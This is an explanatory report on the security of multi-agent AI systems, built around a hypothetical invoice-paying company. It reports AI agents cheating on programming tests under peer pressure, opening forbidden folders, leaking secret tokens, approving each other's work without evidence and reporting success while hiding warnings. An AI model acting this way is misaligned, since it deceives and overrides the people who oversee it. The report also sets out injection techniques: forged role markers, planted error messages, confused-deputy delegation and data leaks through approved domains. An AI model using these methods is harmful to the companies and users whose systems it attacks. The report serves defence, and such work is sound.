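| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled about as often as GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, so its lower score in the simpler test does not mean it reads frames well in general.

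In these tests, the attacker could insert text into tool results with quotation marks and line breaks unescaped. AgentDojo normally escapes such characters, so the results are not comparable with its usual scores. The attacker still could not insert a reserved token, so software could have recovered every boundary correctly.

### Why training can move the weakness

The correct rule is simple: find the most recent reserved marker and read the role written after it. Edelman and colleagues show by construction that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can do this with only two layers. One layer records what precedes each word. The next looks for words that name a role and gives such a word at position $j$ a score proportional to

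$$1 + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}},$$

where $s_j^{\text{real}}$ is close to 1 if a real marker comes just before the word and close to 0 otherwise, and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ does the same for a forged marker. Among equal scores, the latest wins. With $\eta=0$ the network always finds the true role. With $\eta=1$ it can follow a forged one.

On any conversation without forged markers, the two settings produce identical activations and answers. Training on ordinary conversations therefore does not favor the correct rule over the vulnerable one. A model can also do well in training by ignoring markers and inferring the source of text only from its content, because short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools.

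Edelman and colleagues measured these habits separately by asking models whether a given snippet belonged to a tool result. One version had content that suggested the wrong sender but no forged markers, and the other had forged markers but random web text in the messages. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by content but often by markers. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. Models therefore differ in which cues they use, and style is not the only one, although Ye and colleagues' account might suggest it is. The results also depended on the exact wording of the question, so they do not establish a fixed ranking.

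The next experiment used very small models trained in stages similar to those of real ones. After learning to hold conversations, these models resisted forged structure but were fooled by misleading content. Further training on examples with misleading content fixed that, but the models then started to be fooled by forged structure. Attacks that combined the two worked both before and after this further training.

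Fine-tuning a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave a similar result. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy against misleading content and another against forged markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen. The figures show how often each version named the correct sender:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
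| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked almost perfectly against its own kind of attack but gave little protection against the other. Good results against familiar injections may therefore be weak evidence that a model has learned to read the frame. Training on a broader mix of attacks could still help, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may fully resist the attacks they tested. But they doubt that adding more examples guarantees a model will learn the correct rule.

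### When the sender is another agent

Some of this applies almost unchanged to the invoice system. If the runtime delivers the reader's reports to the payer as tool results, a compromised reader can forge a request from the human user inside a report. The experiments tested nearly the same situation, with attacker-controlled text in a tool result posing as the user. There is no obvious reason the payer's model would recognize the boundary more reliably when the text comes from an agent instead of a web page.

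Applying these results to the reader posing as the reviewer requires an inference, because neither Ye and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues tested one agent posing as another. The fake approval that reached Safin and colleagues' Validator in another agent's summary is closer to this case, but it was a plain claim rather than a forged message boundary.

Models may well be worse at telling agents apart than at telling users from tools. Developers train models extensively on the difference between users and tools, but labels like "reader" and "reviewer" are usually ordinary text, and the invoice company's labels probably never appeared in their training data. Plain claims about who is speaking also raised Userness in Ye and colleagues' tests, and a forged label from the reviewer is such a claim.

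On the other hand, if all four agents run on the same model, the reviewer may have no distinctive style that an attacker could imitate to make a forgery convincing. An agent with a narrow job may also find an unexpected instruction suspicious, whatever name is on it.

When agents share a model, one may treat another's claims partly as conclusions it has already reached, even if nobody forges anything. Ye and colleagues had each of their four models write the assistant's replies, then marked those replies as tool output. The models' activations still registered the text as their own output, with scores between 85% and 98%. A report from an agent that shares the receiver's model is also text written by that model, so it may register the same way.

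Models can also confuse themselves. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. A payer that did this could write its own approval for a payment.

A direct test could copy Edelman and colleagues' comparison. The reviewer would send a set of approvals under its own name, and the reader would put identical approvals in its own reports, formatted as messages from the reviewer. The ratio of the two payment rates would show how much the frame protects when a model has to interpret it.

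### Escaping and filtering

Escaping replaces characters that an attacker could use to imitate the layout of a message. Edelman and colleagues repeated their AgentDojo test with tool results in two common data formats. In YAML, AgentDojo's default, Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack, but GPT-5.4 obeyed the forged user 86.6% as often as the real one. In JSON, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, GPT-5.4 obeyed the forged user 82.6% as often as the real one, and Claude Opus 5 did so 83.6% as often. Escaping is still worth doing because software depends on it, but a forged message boundary can fool a model even when no parser would accept it.

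Random strings around each message probably have the same weakness, because the attackers in these experiments could not produce the true markers either and still succeeded with imitations.

The runtime could also delete anything that looks like a marker, but an attacker can imitate markers in many ways. Chang and colleagues found that a format copied from one model could fool another, and that markers altered enough to get past a rule-based filter still worked.

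### Probes as detectors

The runtime can always identify the true sender, so it can compare that sender with the role the model's activations suggest. Edelman and colleagues built a detector on this idea for two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. They trained linear probes on artificial conversations made of random tokens to distinguish tool messages from user and assistant messages. The detector raises an alarm if a probe classifies any token in a tool result as part of a user or assistant message. It uses the highest token score, not the average, so an attacker can't hide a short forgery in a long harmless message.

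Asking the model who sent a passage also caught all the basic attacks on both models. But when the injected text told the model to give a false answer, detection by this method fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, while the probes still caught every case.

In a wider test, the probes caught more than 99% of successful attacks, with no false alarms on 2,156 harmless runs and conversations. If those samples are independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.14%. At that rate, a company whose agents exchange 10,000 messages a day could get about 14 false alarms daily.

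The detection rate counts only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. This is reasonable, since the others did no harm, but it means the rate doesn't show what share of all attempted attacks the probes catch. The attacks also came from a fixed set, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against someone who could keep testing new text against them.

The method has further limits in the invoice system. It needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model must rely on the provider to run it. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic describes using linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. A probe that separates tools from users cannot show that the reader is posing as the reviewer if both agents' messages arrive in the same role. Detecting that would take a probe trained on the agents' own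 labels, and it is unclear whether models represent those labels distinctly enough. Honest reports could cause false alarms, because they are written by a model and may resemble assistant text.

The probe looks only for a mismatch between the sender and the apparent speaker, so it cannot detect a false invoice amount.

### Building the sender into the model

Another approach gives the model a stronger signal than a marker at the start of each message. Edelman and colleagues describe three versions from earlier work. Role embeddings add a signal for the sender to every token, so even the end of a long message is labeled. Position gaps add a jump between messages in the numbers that encode each token's position. Separate input streams keep each role's text apart instead of joining everything into one sequence.

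All three designs address the cause more directly than a filter does, because an attacker who controls only the text cannot change the signal. The model still has to learn to use the signal, and it may keep relying on wording if that works in training. According to Edelman and colleagues, the original studies report better resistance to prompt injection but did not test forged markers, so it is unknown whether these designs would have stopped the attacks that fooled the models above. They also require changing the model itself, which the invoice company cannot do.

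The company can change the payment tool so that, before sending money, it looks in the runtime's records for a message from the reviewer approving the same invoice, amount and account. If the payer's model has mistaken the reader's text for an approval, the tool finds no such message and blocks the payment. This protects only decisions that ordinary software can check. When the payer has to weigh a colleague's advice or interpret an unusual request, its model still has to work out who is speaking.

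## What harm can a compromised agent do through its own reports?

If the payment tool checks the runtime's records for the reviewer's approval, an attacker who controls the reader has to get the reviewer to approve a bad invoice. The simplest way is to have the reader send the reviewer a false report. The report arrives under the reader's own name, and writing such reports is the reader's job, so nothing in the frame would make the reviewer doubt it.

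### Why the other agents cannot check the report

The reviewer can catch some lies by checking the reader's report against the purchase order, but a delivery surcharge or a supplier's new bank account may appear only in the invoice. The other agents can't check those details because only the reader opens the invoice, which protects them from any instructions hidden in it.

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement. If the reader reports a wrong account number, anyone who looks at the invoice could correct it. But suppose the supplier warns in its email that criminals are sending invoices in its name, and the reader reports the invoice without the warning. Everything in the report is true, and the reviewer, which never saw the warning, has no reason to look for it.

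A summary can also mislead by including only some of the facts. If the company asks the reader to compare three suppliers' offers, the reader can give the strengths of one and the weaknesses of the other two without saying anything false.

Faulty code is different because the recipient can inspect all of it. But a compromised coding agent can write a program that fails only in a case the attacker has chosen, and finding that flaw may take as much effort as writing the program.

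### Experiments with one faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, without telling the other agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors while still doing its job, or altered its messages directly, by default changing 20% of the lines of each message. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles with traps, translation, and judging which of two answers was better.

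| Structure | How messages move | Average drop in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way along a chain | 23.7 |
| Flat | Both ways between all agents | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | Both ways between some agents, with another agent above them | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the agent at the top, which can compare several answers to the same question. The invoice system is closer to the linear case because its one reader produces only one version of each invoice. However, the paper tested only two systems with each structure, and these also differed in other ways. Its conclusion also gives larger drops for the hierarchical structure, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact sizes.

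The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current ones. Better models may notice more errors, but they may also be better at deceiving other agents. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the faulty agent's instructions, the average drop was 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make errors without getting caught.

Small errors often did more damage than large ones. When the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the systems did better, because the errors became obvious enough for other agents to ask for corrections. Code with syntax errors did less damage than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In one example, an agent noticed a bug but accepted the same faulty line when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all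 six systems.

The researchers also tested two protections on the weaker structures. The Challenger gives every agent an added instruction to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors. In a linear system called Self-collaboration, a faulty coder reduced accuracy on programming tasks from 76.2% to 43.3%. The Challenger raised accuracy to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%.

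This large recovery depended on the task, because the Inspector could read both the programming problem and the code. In the invoice system, it would see the reader's report but not the invoice, so it could correct a sum that did not add up but not a false bank account. Compromising the Inspector would also give an attacker more control than compromising the reader, because the Inspector can rewrite every message.

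*TAMAS* includes newer tests of compromised agents, using teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and ten models. Three of its six attack types, with 50 cases each, replace an agent's instructions with malicious ones. A "Byzantine" agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, colluding agents work together towards the attacker's goal, and contradicting agents with similar jobs give conflicting information.

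*TAMAS* concludes that multi-agent systems are highly vulnerable to its attacks as a whole. But it describes Byzantine behaviour as easier to detect than persuasive behaviour, so its Byzantine cases are not a good test of a reader agent that tells one plausible lie. With contradicting agents, an attack also counts as successful if the task is left unfinished. An unfinished task is real harm, but the company would notice it much sooner than a payment to the wrong account.

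### How a small error becomes a consensus

A false claim can gain support as agents repeat it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through six common frameworks. They count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The group reaches a false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

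They model the spread like that of a disease. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads, $\beta$ is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to a reader in one round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one agent in $\mathcal N(i)$ passes the claim to agent $i$.

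With $\beta=0.37$, a reviewer that receives the claim only from the reader has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. If the coordinator and another agent have adopted the claim and also repeat it to the reviewer, the chance rises to $1-0.63^3$, or 75%. But all three may be repeating the same report, in which case the reviewer has no more evidence than before.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to experiments with four arrangements of agents:

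| Arrangement | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything passes through one central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Agents in successive layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layers with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The values of $\delta$ are the most worrying, because even the highest means that an agent dropped the error only about once in forty rounds. Agents in the decentralised group were the least likely to pass on the error at each contact, but almost all of them ended up with it because each heard it from many others.

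From the equation, Xie and colleagues derive a test for whether a rare error will start to grow. It will if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $A$ is the table of who reads whom and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back into one another. For four agents that all read each other, $\rho(A)=3$, so with $\beta=0.37$ the left side is 1.11, far above any fitted $\delta$.

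The test is less useful for a one-way pipeline. If the reader reports to the reviewer and the reviewer to the payer, no message comes back, so the agents can't confirm each other's errors in circles and $\rho(A)=0$. The test then predicts no growth, but a false report can still reach the payer. If each of the two steps passes it on with probability 0.92, it reaches the payer about 85% of the time.

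Xie and colleagues propose a plug-in that tracks which earlier messages each claim came from and intervenes when an error spreads, without changing which agents talk to each other. They report that it prevented the final infection in at least 89% of runs. In the invoice system, the plug-in's record could show the reviewer that three apparent confirmations all came from one report. The plug-in would still need the invoice or another reference to check whether that report was true. Xie and colleagues' definition of a factual error also assumes such a reference.

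### Leading others by example

A compromised agent can also mislead other agents by describing its own conduct. If it reports that it skipped a required check to meet a deadline, other agents may start skipping the check too, even though it never ordered them to.

The security company Check Point published an experiment on this in October 2026. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes how the company placed one agent in a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent needed a file from that folder for its report, so obeying meant saying that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates that the researchers had written in advance for ten teammates.

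The agent opened the folder less often when teammates argued for doing so. Without such arguments, it opened the folder 33% of the time. It did so 11% of the time when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and that several of them had already read the file, 9% when they compared the costs and benefits, and 17% when a teammate asked it to return a favour.

The result was very different when teammates first promised to obey and later reported opening the folder. A single such reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In a separate series of runs, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a response to new information, while pressure is easier to recognise when an agent argues for a violation from the start.

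A compromised agent that can post only under its own name can produce the single reversal but not the eight. An increase of 15 percentage points is still substantial, since the attacker needs only one success. To produce more reversals, the agent needs more names or real followers. The limits on new identities discussed earlier address extra names, but followers are harder to prevent. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, so one reversal might lead to others. The main experiment could not measure how often that happens, because its teammates were scripted and could not be influenced. It also tested only one model in one scenario. Check Point sells controls for this problem.

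Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how one teammate's statements influence other agents, using seven models. They formed 420 teams of three agents and gave each agent a programming task in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. An agent could report the contradiction or cheat, for example by writing the expected answer directly into the code. A scripted fourth teammate either said nothing, said it had reported the problem, or said it had cheated and that everyone did.

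| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

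The cheating teammate made little difference on average but had a large effect on DeepSeek. The GPT agents never read the teammate's message, and most had already cheated before it arrived. The Claude agents usually read it and never followed it. One teammate's message therefore seems to matter most when a model is undecided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found a related pattern in experiments on opinions. Models were stable under low pressure, then shifted sharply at a threshold that differed by model.

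Other agents also picked up the teammate's excuse. After the confession, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some called cheating "the team norm", although they had heard this from only one agent.

Agents are much more likely to copy a bad example once the system has accepted it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, describes 17 experiments in which an automatic check passed faulty solutions and the results entered a record that other agents could see. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in one experiment went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after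 the researchers planted one violation.

Newsroom America reports that 59 of 172 workers still cheated even when a reviewing agent rejected nearly every improper solution. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but Vaid found that most agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that a cheat had already been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

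At the invoice company, one successful lie can therefore do more damage than the payment it causes. If a false report leads the reviewer to approve an invoice without a purchase order, and the approval goes into shared memory, later agents may treat it as a precedent.

Direct requests can also work in other settings. The research firm AE Studio gave coding agents a broken service to repair and a secret token to protect. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but required the coding agents to hand over the token and run an unknown script first. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that the agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Check Point's agent resisted a request to return a favour, but these agents stood to gain something they needed. The results varied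 by model, and GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials.

### What a vote of five reviewers can do

An obvious defence is to ask several agents and follow the majority. Suppose five reviewers judge every invoice, each errs 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three err:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k}=0.00856.$$

So the error rate falls from 10% to 0.86%. If an attacker controls one reviewer and it always votes wrongly, two errors among the other four are enough:

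$$1-(0.9)^4-4(0.1)(0.9)^3=0.0523.$$

The majority now errs in 5.2% of cases, about six times as often as before but still less often than a single honest reviewer. With two compromised reviewers, it errs in 27.1% of cases, so the company would do better to ask a single honest reviewer. With three, the attacker decides every vote.

Now suppose that all five reviewers are honest but rely on a report from the compromised reader, which has replaced the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. Approval is the correct conclusion from the report, and each reviewer reaches it 90% of the time, so the majority approves the payment 99.1% of the time. The attacker does better against five reviewers than against one, because the vote removes the occasional mistakes that would have blocked the payment.

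More generally, if a share $q$ of reports is false in this way, the majority errs with probability

$$0.9914\,q + 0.0086\,(1-q).$$

With $q=5\%$, the rate is 5.8%. Adding more reviewers brings the rate closer to $q$ but never below it, because they all judge the same report. An attacker who controls the reader can also choose which invoices to lie about, so $q$ is 100% for those invoices.

Honest reviewers can also fail together, for example because they run on the same model and share a weakness. Suppose each of five reviewers still errs 10% of the time, but in 5% of cases all five make the same mistake. The majority then errs in about 5.1% of cases, instead of 0.86% if their errors were independent. That is nearly as bad as having one compromised reviewer, but testing each reviewer alone would not reveal the problem because their individual error rates are unchanged.

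Letting the reviewers discuss the case can weaken the vote further. UA.News' *Anthropic study flags ethical risks of AI agent teams* mentions research from Emory and Stanford in which teams of agents failed to match their best member, even when they knew which member was the expert. The teams compromised between the expert's answer and the other members' answers, and larger teams did worse. If one reviewer has seen the original invoice and four have not, its objection could be lost in the same way.

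The company could instead let any reviewer block a payment. One reviewer with the right information could then stop the attacker. But five independent reviewers that each err 10% of the time would wrongly block 41% of legitimate invoices, and a single compromised reviewer could block them all.

### Checking reports against the source

The most direct remedy is to give a second agent its own access to the invoice and compare the two reports before any payment. If an attacker took over the first agent through its memory or one of its tools, the second is unaffected as long as it doesn't share that memory or tool. If one agent then lies, the two reports will disagree, and a person can resolve the disagreement.

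Hidden instructions in the invoice are a harder case, because both readers open the invoice. Suppose the instructions take over each reader 30% of the time. If the two outcomes were independent, both readers would be taken over 9% of the time. If exactly the same invoices took over both, the figure would be 30%, and both readers would report the same false account, the one given in the instructions. Using different models should bring the result closer to 9%, though attacks often work on more than one model. The second reader also requires another model call for every invoice and is one more agent exposed to whatever strangers send.

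Where possible, the second source should be a record the attacker cannot write to. Ordinary software can compare the account number in the report with the one on file for the supplier, and hold the payment if they differ. Someone then has to confirm the new account by calling a number the company already had. The call takes time, but it is needed only for the few invoices where the account has changed.

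Another approach is to require evidence with each claim. The reader could quote the line that contains the amount and give its position in the file, and software could check that the quotation is exact. The reader could no longer invent a figure, but it could still quote the wrong line or leave out the supplier's warning. An agent that reads the quotation is also exposed to any hidden instructions in it.

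Evidence is most useful when the recipient can check the whole claim. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. One agent found a way to make the checking system accept trivial statements in place of the real problems. Other agents inspected the suspicious proofs in the shared library, warned their peers and filed complaints. But agents also learned how to cheat from the library, because it automatically included every accepted proof.

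Agents may also ignore a requirement for evidence when it is inconvenient. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents check each other's work and told them to approve it only after seeing the complete log. According to *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę. Naukowcy ostrzegają*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn. Both agents earned points for verdicts that matched the truth. In 66% of rounds they approved each other's work without the full log.

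Most of the work was correct, so approving it was usually right, but a compromised partner would have benefited from the same habit. The invoice company can avoid this problem by having the runtime reject any report without supporting evidence, and passing a link to the stored file instead of copying a long document into a message.

Using different models reduces the chance of shared mistakes, but the company must then test and maintain several models, and a weaker one may add more errors than it removes. If five different models all read the same false report, they still have only one account of the invoice. Using different models also does not prevent agents from influencing each other. Ozer and colleagues formed 60 teams with models from three developers. Cheating rose from 60.0% with a silent teammate to 71.7% after a confession, and the honest message did not reduce it. They treat these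 figures as only descriptive, because chance affected which models ended up in which teams.

Omissions need a separate check. The runtime can count incoming emails and require a report on each, so the agent reading them cannot hide an entire invoice. If the report form had a field for warnings, an agent hiding one would have to write "none", leaving a false statement that a later audit could find. A one-sided comparison of three suppliers leaves no false statement to find, so someone has to read the original offers to notice the bias.

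## How can a compromised agent misuse the authority it already holds?

Besides sending false reports, an attacker who controls the reader can misuse the reader's permissions without impersonating another agent, and sometimes without lying. The most serious case is the confused deputy, in which the reader makes a request it is allowed to make, and an agent with more permissions responds by doing something the reader is not allowed to do.

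### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To let the compiler record statistics about its use, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

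The obvious repairs did not work well. Blocking that one file name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who had a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a given file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

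His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for a file that the customer can already write to. A customer who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct output there. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, show a version for Unix-like systems in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name.

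Almost the same accident could happen in the invoice system. Suppose the reader may ask the payer to save a payment slip under a file name that the reader chooses. The payer can also write to the supplier register, because it records the date of each payment there. A compromised reader could give the register's name as the file name, and the payer would overwrite the register. If the reader had to pass a capability instead of a file name, it could not do this, because it would have no capability for the register.

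A language model is a harder deputy to protect than a compiler. Tymshare's customer had one field to abuse, while an attacker can send the payer any argument for using any of its tools. If the payer holds capabilities for both the slip and the register, a persuasive message may still lead it to use the wrong one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities as the remedy for confused deputies among AI agents. But they help much less if an agent keeps many of them, so the runtime has to supply only those the current task requires.

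### A support ticket with an administrator's access

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni disclosed a modern version of the problem in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal support requests. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research at the time, created a user account that could submit tickets but not read other people's. He used it to submit a ticket with instructions hidden in the description.

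An administrator then asked a ticket-sorting agent to process the ticket. The agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the low-privileged user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

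Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Now Assist put agents published to the same channel in one team, marked each of them as available to the others, and used a model that supported agent discovery. By default, the agents also ran with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, so they carried out the attacker's instructions with the administrator's access.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello agreeing that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", which he found more alarming than a bug. Both positions are reasonable, because every individual access was within the administrator's rights, but the settings let the writer of a ticket use the access of whoever opened it.

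The disclosure describes tests on a system that Costello set up, not an attack on a customer. AppOmni (2025) launched a product against such attacks that month, but its main advice doesn't require buying anything. It recommends that tools that change records or send email wait for a person's approval, and that operators put agents in small teams that each do one job, so that a ticket-sorting agent cannot find one with broad access.

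### Delegation hijacked by an error message

The ServiceNow ticket contained an instruction to look for help, but planted text can steer delegation without one. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows this with an attack that begins when a user asks a team of agents to open a file. The file contains a false error message claiming that it can only be read by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the error to the coordinator, which treats it as an ordinary obstacle and tells a code-running agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker control of the computer.

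The file-reading agent may have reported the file accurately, and the coordinator is allowed to order other agents to run code. The attack works because coordinators choose the next step from status reports, and a report about a file can contain whatever the file's author wrote. Triedman and colleagues call the agents that pass on such requests confused deputies, since the attacker's request reaches the coordinator as the output of a trusted agent.

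The tests covered three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. In one version, a web page led the agents to download the malicious file. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded between 58% and 90% of the time across five ways of organising the agents. When the user openly asked GPT-4o systems to run such a program, the systems never ran it, and they refused outright 72% of the time. Older prompt-injection texts worked at most 1% of the time. Results varied a lot by model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the web version succeeded between 2% and 60% of the time.

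One agent's refusal or warning did not always protect the team. In one run, the coding agent declined to write the malicious program, another agent wrote it as an example of something dangerous, and the code-running agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but told the coordinator only that it had succeeded. The coordinator then ordered it to run the code.

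Current models may well recognise a false error that fooled GPT-4o, but when they don't, they may be better at carrying out the attacker's plan. On CrewAI, local files designed to make agents collect and send out personal data succeeded 37% to 65% of the time with GPT-4o as coordinator, and 23% to 42% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Triedman and colleagues suggest that stronger coordinators complete long sequences of steps more reliably. They did not test defences, but the attack suggests that a rule should limit which files the code-running agent may run, because without one the coordinator's judgement is the only protection.

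### Requests relayed between agents and tools

A request can also gain authority as it moves from one protocol to another. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting in his Internet-Draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). In the sequence he describes, planted text leads an agent to call an internal service through MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. The agent then delegates a task to another agent through the A2A protocol, and the recipient trusts the task because it trusts the sender. Finally, the recipient may deal with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

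The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) attributes the attacks it describes to designers' assumption that each protocol would operate alone. Message framing should prevent one of these attacks, in which a malicious agent impersonates another to reach new tools, but it does not prevent the others. For example, when an MCP result leads an agent to delegate an A2A task, the sender's name on that task is correct.

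iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection rather than a new kind of attack. He is right about how it begins, but a separate term is still useful for the later steps, because a system might reject a request from a stranger and accept the same request from its own agent.

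Most of the evidence concerns the tools that agents call. An MCP server often accepts a web address from an agent and fetches it. If the server does not check where the address leads, whoever steers the agent can make the server contact machines inside the company's network that outsiders cannot reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The server is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses its own access to fetch an address the agent supplied.

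Mohiuddin predicted in May 2026 that teams with no common code or owner would all make this mistake. By October, he had reported it to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five had fixed it, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said five US federal government servers still had open findings. In JPMorgan's case, one tool checked addresses against a list of approved domains, while another tool beside it fetched any address.

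Several of these findings rest on Mohiuddin's own account, but the one about Google is well documented. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that Google's server cleaned up the text an agent supplied but did not control redirects, so an acceptable address could forward the server to a forbidden one. That flaw has a severity of 8.0 out of 10, while iXBT gives 2.7 for a related flaw at the security company Rapid7. The fixes show that the weakness is common, but not that an attacker has taken a request through the whole chain. Syed also reports that his scanner's results came from test servers he had deliberately built with the flaws.

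His draft explains why checking a site's name is not enough. The owner of a domain can point it to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal machine a moment later, when the server connects. The server must therefore check the IP address when it connects and again after every redirect. The operating system should also block connections to places the server never needs, in case the server's own check fails.

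### Leaks through approved destinations

An agent that can reach only approved destinations can still leak data if the attacker can read what arrives at one of them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes two examples. In ForcedLeak, an attacker submitted hidden instructions through a company's online sales form. A Salesforce agent that processed the form looked up sensitive records and sent them out in an image URL, whose domain was still on Salesforce's list of approved sites. In ContextCrush, poisoned documentation led a coding agent to copy local files into a GitHub issue, where the attacker could read them.

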